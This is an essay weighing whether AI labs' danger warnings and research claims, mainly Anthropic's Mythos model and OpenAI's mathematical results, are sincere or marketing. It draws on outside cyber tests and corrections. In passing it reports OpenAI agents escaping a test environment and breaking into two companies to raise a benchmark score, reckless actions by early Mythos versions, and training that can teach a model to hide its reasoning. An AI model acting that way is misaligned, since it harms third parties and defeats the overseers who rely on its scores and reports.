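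David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, thought Anthropic's warnings were aimed at lawmakers. In October 2025 he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit a company it is supposed to restrain. A large lab can afford lawyers and safety tests that would bankrupt a start-up, so strict rules might protect it from competition. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei published a long rebuttal and that the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His firm had invested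 in Anthropic, so his support is weak evidence.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published nearly the opposite accusation, that executives call AI dangerous to keep regulators away. Anyone who accepts both accusations will see whatever the government does as proof of fear-based marketing.

Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, has a simpler explanation. He thinks companies about to sell shares want to calm a public that has turned against AI. The explanations lead to different predictions, so each could turn out to be wrong.

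| Critic | Who responds to the fear | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bourne | Investors | Investors withdraw after a warning |
| Vinsel | Critics and reporters | Critics check the claimed powers before discussing them |
| Sacks | Lawmakers | New restrictions fall hardest on the company that gave the warning |
| Marcus | Buyers of shares and a hostile public | The same people gave the same warning with nothing to sell |

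### Older worries and unflattering admissions

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canada's parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call the fear of extinction a corporate stunt. He said the concerns went back decades and he had worked in the field for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed, according to the testimony on openparliament.ca. He conceded that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. But he thought they were mostly desperate, because they believed they were a few years from building something that scared them and didn't believe anyone could stop the race.

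Krueger's history shows that AI companies didn't invent the fear, but it doesn't explain why they repeat it. A company can advertise with a fear that already existed, as alarm companies do when they describe burglaries.

A defender of Anthropic argued in an online discussion that companies selling software to businesses rarely tell customers it might be extremely dangerous, and even more rarely admit mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Anthropic had disclosed one such mistake: it had accidentally trained a model on the model's own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

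Olson's psychological explanation can account for some of these admissions, but it doesn't distinguish warnings that a product is powerful from warnings that it is faulty. A carmaker praises its car when it calls the car dangerously fast, but not when it admits that the brakes sometimes fail. Anthropic's documents on Mythos contained both kinds of warning, and the ones about its power got most of the attention.

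### The April announcement

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 with a video, a blog post and a system card of about 245 pages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill could help defenders repair software or criminals attack it. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organizations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity, in a program called Project Glasswing. Early users reportedly included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase.

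Much of the card was less alarming than the headlines. Anthropic concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low", and thought that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use Mythos, though it was very unsure of this. It called Mythos its best-aligned model by nearly every measure, but described reckless actions by early versions. It reported that, after a 24-hour safety review, its staff had started using Mythos on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic said in a footnote that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

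The publicity stressed that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Thomas Friedman, a columnist at The New York Times, went much further, writing that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organization and country would be able to hack major infrastructure. His warning also advertised the power of Anthropic's model, as Vinsel says critics do for the companies they criticize.

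Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that Altman made the accusation on a podcast later that month. He compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and sells a shelter for $100 million, but only to customers they choose. He acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real, but thought fear was also a good way to justify limiting control of AI to a small group.

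Altman was a direct competitor, and critics had long said the same about him. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* had used him as its first example of "AI Panic Marketing". Within months, OpenAI also restricted its own models, having concluded that some were too good at hacking to offer to everyone without limits. In June it offered its GPT-5.6 models at first only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the US government's request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later model the company had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also said it applied tighter limits to accounts it considered risky.

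### What the skeptics found

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus wrote, "I feel that we were played." His reasons were that Anthropic had tested Mythos on software with an important protection turned off, that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only somewhat better than other recent models. He still thought the demonstration proved that governments and companies needed to prepare.

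Test results support the complaint about easy tests. Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time in one test, compared with 1% for Anthropic's previous model. But the test used a copy of Firefox without some of its defenses, and nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that the browser's makers had since fixed. Without those two flaws, Mythos succeeded 4.4% of the time. Anthropic ran this second test itself and published the result, so readers of its documents could see that the 72% figure was misleading. Most people who heard that figure probably never saw the lower one.

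In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Mythos's skill wasn't new. He recalls that Anthropic had credited its previous model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 serious flaws. On a standard cybersecurity test, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considers solid incremental progress. But Mythos also failed about half as often, at 16.9% against 33.4%, so the scores don't settle whether the improvement was small.

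Newport also reported that eight cheap models had all found a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a sign of Mythos's ability. This was much weaker evidence than it seemed. One of his readers pointed out that the researchers had shown those models the faulty code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. Locating the faulty code is a large part of the work. The reader added that Newport had counted the experiment twice, because a second expert he cited was describing the same one.

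The security researcher Bruce Schneier, working from similar evidence, said in the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* that Mythos "might not be" the step change people believed it was. His doubt was reasonable in April, when very few outsiders had used the model.

Commentators also disagreed about whether Mythos had broken the trend in AI progress. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who used an index that combines many benchmarks. Naam found that Mythos was a jump for Anthropic but not for the industry, because earlier Claude models had trailed OpenAI's and Mythos was narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison meant much. If Naam was right, Anthropic could truthfully call Mythos a leap over its last model and still give people the wrong idea about progress across the industry.

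### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already published its own tests of Mythos when Neowin reported that nobody could independently verify Anthropic's claims. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested whether models could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

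Mythos's three successes in ten attempts could alone be luck, even though Opus 4.6 never finished in its ten. If the two models were equally good and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three would belong to Mythos about one time in ten. Average progress is better evidence because it uses every attempt. Mythos completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

AISI called this a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The test network had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended company. Willison (2026) thought the results backed up Anthropic's claims about finding flaws. The results didn't support Friedman's fear that any criminal could use such a model to hack any major infrastructure.

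In AISI's May tests, a newer version of Mythos did better than both the first version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). On December 1, AISI published results for later OpenAI models on a much harder network, where it had not deliberately planted any vulnerabilities.

| AISI's report | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
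|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Small, weakly defended | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Small, weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Industrial | None |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Small, weakly defended | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Industrial | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Hardened | 11 of 11 completed |
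| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened | 12 of 12 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat the hardened network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had turned off the safeguards that the public would meet. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and no security team was watching for them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

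The later results favor Anthropic's warning over the skeptics' reassurance. Newport had suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 adjusted to do better on a few benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's findings. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that rate, and that Mythos became the first AI model to clear all of AISI's simulations. But the skeptics were right to doubt that Mythos was uniquely capable, since a second company had a model with comparable skills within weeks.

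### Washington's reversals

By June Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the second with stronger safeguards. On June 12 the US government banned foreign nationals, including those employed by American companies, from using either model. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. The government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide by July 1, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Union had won an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days.

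Anthropic therefore couldn't sell either of its two newest models for almost two weeks, and Fable 5 was unavailable for a few days longer. This is poor support for Sacks's theory, since the first severe restriction fell on the company that had given the warning and didn't burden start-ups. It's also hard to reconcile with the idea that warning of danger keeps regulators away. The administration had promised to regulate AI lightly, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the Mythos announcement pushed the administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper.

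The attention increased scrutiny more than it improved policy. Chatham House criticized the sudden changes as confusing and warned that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments need.

### Calls to slow down before two share listings

In early June, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they had filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public. On June 4, Anthropic called for a system that would let the world pause the development of the most advanced AI. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. OpenAI then predicted that AI would reach this stage by March 2028 and suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary.

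Marcus told the news agency AFP that this talk came across as "pre-IPO marketing", meaning publicity before a company first sells shares to the public. According to AFP's report, published in The Star as *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, both labs were releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks. The report also quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, as saying the real danger was already present in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power.

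A prediction that AI will soon design better AI can frighten voters and excite investors. But a worldwide slowdown would delay the products that investors were about to pay for, so proposing one was an odd way to raise a share price. The proposals also carried little risk for Anthropic, because it would pause only if no competitor took advantage, and few people expected that condition to be met soon. Outsiders can't judge Anthropic's sincerity from the condition, since a company might insist on it either because pausing alone achieves little or because it would then never have to pause.

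The calls gained more substance in July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later supported pacing AI development and said OpenAI had helped word a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed. They asked the US government to support an international system for slowing AI, and wrote that no lab could slow down alone.

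Marcus's explanation fits the petition less well than the June announcements. Some signers worked at Google and Meta, whose shares had been publicly traded for years. Employees who own company shares would also lose money if a slowdown reduced profits.

### What staff told Axios

On November 24, after Anthropic had gone public, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use.

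The report resembles typical doomsday hype in one respect, since rumors of a secret and terrifyingly clever model could please shareholders. But it also contains criticism that companies would not want to publicize. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with the dangers, and sources feared they would put profits first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security.

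Outsiders can check only some of the employees' claims. Unreleased models had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so the employees were right that such models were powerful and sometimes escaped control. But the public hasn't seen the tests needed to judge whether the newest models are too dangerous ever to release.

### Four tests for a warning

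Four questions help to separate a warning from sales talk: whether outsiders confirmed it, whether the speaker lost anything by giving it, whether it predates the speaker's commercial interest, and whether the speaker acted on it. Outside confirmation shows whether a warning is true, even if the speaker is greedy. The other three answers are evidence of whether the speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can be wrong.

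AISI confirmed that Mythos was better at hacking than earlier models and could take over a small, weakly defended network, but not that it could defeat good defenses or that releasing it would have caused a disaster. These findings solidly support what the system card reported, but offer much less support for what Friedman inferred from it.

How much Anthropic lost is harder to judge. It gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, but it was offering Fable 5 less than ten weeks later. One critic suggested that Mythos wasn't ready, in which case Anthropic lost little by waiting. It probably lost more from the June suspension, but the government imposed that, so it isn't evidence of Anthropic's motives. As with the delay of the first Claude, a loss is good evidence of sincerity only if the company expected and accepted it.

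Newport argued that Mythos wasn't special because security researchers had worried about the hacking risks of language models since the first consumer versions. That history also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the danger to sell a product. The timing of the Mythos announcement still helped the company, because it came about two months before Anthropic filed to sell shares.

Anthropic's conduct mostly matched its warning. It restricted Mythos though its own policy didn't require it to, and gave its next public model stronger safeguards. But according to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers have reportedly helped the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, while the system card had described a program for defense. Anthropic also went on to build stronger models.

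The same questions give different answers for the other two warnings.

| Question | June calls to slow down | Staff fears in November |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders confirm it? | Partly, because AI agents did escape control in July | Only in part, since outsiders can't test the models |
| Did it cost the speaker? | Very little unless rivals also agreed to stop | Sources risked their jobs, and a slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they own |
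| Is it older than the commercial interest? | OpenAI had made a similar proposal in 2023, before its share filing but after it began selling AI | The general fear is, but these models are new |
| Did conduct follow? | OpenAI paused training after the breach, and both labs kept releasing models | Both companies described new precautions or delays |

A warning can pass all four tests and still be effective advertising. Willison quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who noticed that models in AISI's April results got further when the testers spent more running them. Breunig concluded that defenders would have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. AI companies sell the computing this requires, so a government test that confirmed the danger also gave their customers a reason to buy more.

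Suppose a bank expects a successful attack to cost $200 million, and thinks that using a model like Mythos would cut the yearly chance of one from 3% to 1%. The model is then worth up to $4 million a year to the bank. If an independent test convinces the bank that the chances are really 6% without the model and 2% with it, the model is worth up to $8 million a year. The test has made the developer's warning more credible and doubled the product's value, but a developer that cared only about safety would have published the same test.

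## Claims that outran the evidence, and what corrected them

Outside testers confirmed the core of Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Many other claims about AI went beyond the evidence, and correcting them took from a few hours to most of a decade.

### Funding cuts, cancer care and cars

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Britain's Science Research Council later asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess progress in AI. Lighthill reported in 1973 that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised. He argued that programs that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities they had to search grew too fast. The British government then stopped funding most university research on AI, and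 major support returned only in 1983.

Historians call such a period an "AI winter". Another began in the late 1980s, after companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain and broke easily. Hype was only one cause. American military funding also shrank in the 1970s because Congress wanted defense research to serve a direct military purpose. But the winters complicate the argument that hype speeds up AI, because hype can raise money for a few years and then drive funders away from good and bad research alike.

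IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then promoted it as a tool for treating cancer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before doctors had used it to treat patients. University of Texas auditors reported this after examining contracts and payments, but gave no opinion on whether the system worked. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents showing that a different Watson product had made unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. Doctors in New York had trained that product largely on invented patients. A hospital may need years to discover that medical advice is poor, while quiz viewers could see immediately whether Watson's answers were correct.

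People who never saw an advertisement for an AI system can still suffer when it fails. Raji and colleagues describe how software that Michigan used to detect benefit fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

Carmakers and their suppliers have also promised too much. Thais recalls that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called self-driving almost "a solved problem" in 2015 and later had to qualify such claims repeatedly. The experiments on system names suggest that "Autopilot" leads people to overestimate what Tesla's cars can do. In April 2024 the US road safety agency also reported a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.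 Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers.

In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a woman standing by the road, and awarded about $243 million against the company. It blamed the rest on the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. That December a California administrative judge ruled that Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled customers.

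### GPT-5 and the expectations set for it

The night before OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*. He compared using the model to talking with a PhD-level expert on any subject. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI showed a chart in which the bar for a score of 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. Altman called this a "mega chart screwup".

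Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 miscounting the letters in ordinary words. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between quick and careful versions of the model made it look worse than it was. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked, but restored it for paying customers after they protested.

GPT-5 was still a solid improvement. The testing group METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. This was close to the existing trend. But some commentators compared GPT-5 with its advance publicity and concluded that AI progress had stalled, which later models soon disproved. Overclaiming can therefore lead people to underestimate AI as well as overestimate it.

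### From old solutions to a new result

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

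Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

The phrase "found solutions" was literally true, since GPT-5 had located existing solutions rather than solving the problems itself. The Decoder reports that Sébastien Bubeck, one of the researchers who used the phrase, knew this. The exaggeration also distracted people from a useful ability. Mathematicians in different fields may describe the same problem in different words, so a solution can go unnoticed for decades, and a model that finds it saves someone from solving the problem again.

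Seven months later, on May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős by finding a counterexample, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Erdős had asked how many pairs of points in a flat pattern can lie exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square, for example, make four such pairs. He conjectured that for large patterns the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, said he was impressed.

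The day after the announcement, Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, but advised readers to view it with skepticism, as with so much else in AI. When OpenAI announced ten further results that August, SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned the false claim from the previous October. Bloom, who had corrected that claim, called the August results "big news" and rated them above the unit distance counterexample. His praise helped OpenAI more because he had publicly contradicted the company before.

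The mathematical results also set off a race. OpenAI says it began using its best model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It then spent millions of dollars on computing, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The rumor that reportedly hurried ChatGPT to market had a similar effect, but in this case OpenAI itself named its rival's success as the reason.

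### 372 problems out of about 4,000

*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described OpenAI's ten August results and the computing they needed. Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't mention how many other problems OpenAI had tried without success. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumor that the number was about 500, which would make the success rate 2%.

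In September OpenAI said that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not say which ones. Mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim. On October 6 the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

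| What OpenAI claimed | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A solution to special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | about 38 | 0.9% |
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |

A 9% success rate is remarkable because experts had failed to solve these problems. Leech and colleagues call it "insanely impressive" but note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. A mathematician relying on that figure would have expected about 1,800 results from 4,000 problems. The two figures may describe different sets of problems, in which case neither is wrong. But someone deciding whether to spend a month working with the model needs to know which set resembles their own problem.

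The figure of 9% could also be too low. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts contain the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems that the company found dull. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed on as well. "That is how open science works," he said, as quoted in Spanish in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A list of failures would let mathematicians see whether the model struggles with particular kinds of question.

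The number of attempts also affects how many mistakes to expect among the announced successes. Suppose a model solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,650. If reviewers miss 1% of the wrong proofs, they will pass about 37 of them, and more than 9% of the announced results will be false. If the model had solved the same 350 problems out of only 400, the same reviewers would probably pass one wrong proof at most. Real models sometimes admit failure, which reduces the number of wrong proofs, but a list of successes is still less reliable if it comes from a much longer list of attempts.

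Thais mentions that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and advertised the result. In 2015 the organizers found that Baidu had used many accounts to submit about 200 entries in six months, although the rules allowed two a week. With enough entries, a team can adjust its system to the test's particular images or get a high score by luck. The organizers caught Baidu because they kept a record of every entry.

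A fixed set of problems chosen by outsiders provides a similar record. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems that can serve as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics, because everyone knows in advance which problems count. In February 2026, OpenAI's model attempted all ten problems in a smaller set posed by a group of mathematicians. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* presents the attempts, so readers can count the failures.

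### What a machine-checked proof adds

A day after publishing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) and that the other two relied on that manuscript's construction. OpenAI said it had found the problem in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Scientific American credited outside experts. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts.

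None of the three withdrawn papers came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean would have caught the sign error, because its checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked papers first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI would have lost little by doing so, since it could have added the other papers as it finished checking them.

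Someone still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is 3 or more. In Lean, the obvious way to write "whole number" includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version of the theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false. Although Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement, it will accept a proof of a true statement that is easier than the one in the paper being checked.

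About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that had code, Xena found about 38, or 13%, for which the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a lesser result in the paper, so Lean hasn't checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "with Lean proofs" in a headline could easily have assumed it did.

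On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the flow of fluids, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI explained the mismatch by saying its models might have produced two different proofs.

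Lean also can't check whether a press release describes a theorem fairly. On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and called this part of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private at first and later released Lean code for it. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes such a weak existence proof unless it also establishes certain properties of the theory. He could make this objection by comparing the theorem with that public document, without finding any fault in the proof.

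A correct proof may still not be new. If OpenAI had put the ten Erdős solutions of October 2025 into Lean, all of them could have passed, because the old papers they came from were right. In August 2026 mathematicians accused OpenAI of failing to credit earlier work behind its new results, which Lean had already verified as correct. The company told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and would make small updates, according to *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

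Checking a claim can also require equipment that few people own. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to check it on his own computer, which ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Machine checking can settle a claim very quickly. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code. The nonprofit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The check meant that nobody had to rely on Anthropic's reputation or on a human referee, who could not have read the proof in a lifetime.

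### The CRISPR-like enzymes

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for gene editing. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater degree than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology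 team couldn't read them.

Both accounts could be true. Two groups that search the same public databases for the same kind of enzyme may well find the same one, especially if the people directing the AI have read the same papers. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much Claude did by itself. Outsiders can't determine that from the enzymes. They would need the agents' instructions, a list of the candidates that people rejected, and evidence of what was in Claude's training data. An independent reviewer could examine these in confidence.

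OpenAI faced a similar accusation over Navier–Stokes from Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem. They alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Lean could verify that the solution was correct, but not where the ideas came from.

### How false claims devalue true ones

A developer that often overclaims will find it harder to convince people when it has achieved something real. Suppose a hospital manager hears that a lab's model can now read X-rays as well as a specialist, and thinks there is a 20% chance that this is true. The lab then announces it officially. If the lab announces 90% of its real feats and also announces a share *f* of feats that turn out to be false, the manager should now believe the claim with probability

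(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *f*)

For example, if 20 of 100 such rumors are true, the lab announces 18 of those 20. If *f* is 30%, it also announces 24 of the 80 false ones, so 18 of its 42 announcements are true, or 43%. If *f* is 5%, it announces only four false ones, so 18 of 22 are true, or 82%. The manager therefore believes an announcement from a careful lab, but thinks the same announcement is probably false if it comes from a careless one.

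Careless labs also harm careful ones. A manager who can't tell which kind of lab is speaking, and thinks the two equally common, should use the average of 30% and 5%. The chance that an announced feat is real is then 56%, which is 26 percentage points lower than if the manager knew the lab was careful. Marcus's reaction to the unit distance result shows this general suspicion, and a government could react to a true warning in the same way.

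The last column below adds an outside test that 95% of real feats pass and 5% of false ones pass by mistake.

| Who makes the announcement | Chance the feat is real | Chance after it also passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| A careless lab (*f* = 30%) | 43% | 93% |
| A lab of unknown type | 56% | 96% |
| A careful lab (*f* = 5%) | 82% | 99% |

The lab's reputation makes a difference of 39 percentage points before the test and about five afterwards. A good test is therefore most useful to an honest lab that people have no particular reason to trust.

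The formula also shows that making fewer announcements doesn't by itself make a lab more believable. If the careless lab halves its publicity, announcing 45% of its real feats and 15% of its false ones, nine of its 21 announcements are true, which is still 43%. The lab gains credibility only if it cuts false claims by a larger proportion than true ones, which requires checking claims before announcing them.

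### Modesty or checkability

In the recent cases, how long a correction took depended largely on what outsiders could inspect.

| Claim | What outsiders could inspect | Time until a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Watson would help doctors treat cancer | Little, until an audit and a leak | More than three years |
| Cars could drive on "Autopilot" | Crash reports, then company records | More than eight years |
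| GPT-5 was like a PhD-level expert | The model itself | Hours |
| GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems | Bloom's website and the old papers | Days at most |
| Three of the 722 manuscripts were correct | The full text | One day |
| Claude had found new enzymes largely by itself | Not the private records of the search | Unresolved in early October |

How quickly a claim is corrected also depends on its subject. A wrong sign is obvious as soon as somebody sees it, whereas a driver-assistance system may fail only once in many thousands of miles. But Tesla could have given its system a more modest name from the start, and IBM could have published tests on real patients before selling Watson's advice. Modesty matters more for products like these because checking them takes so long that people may die before it is complete.

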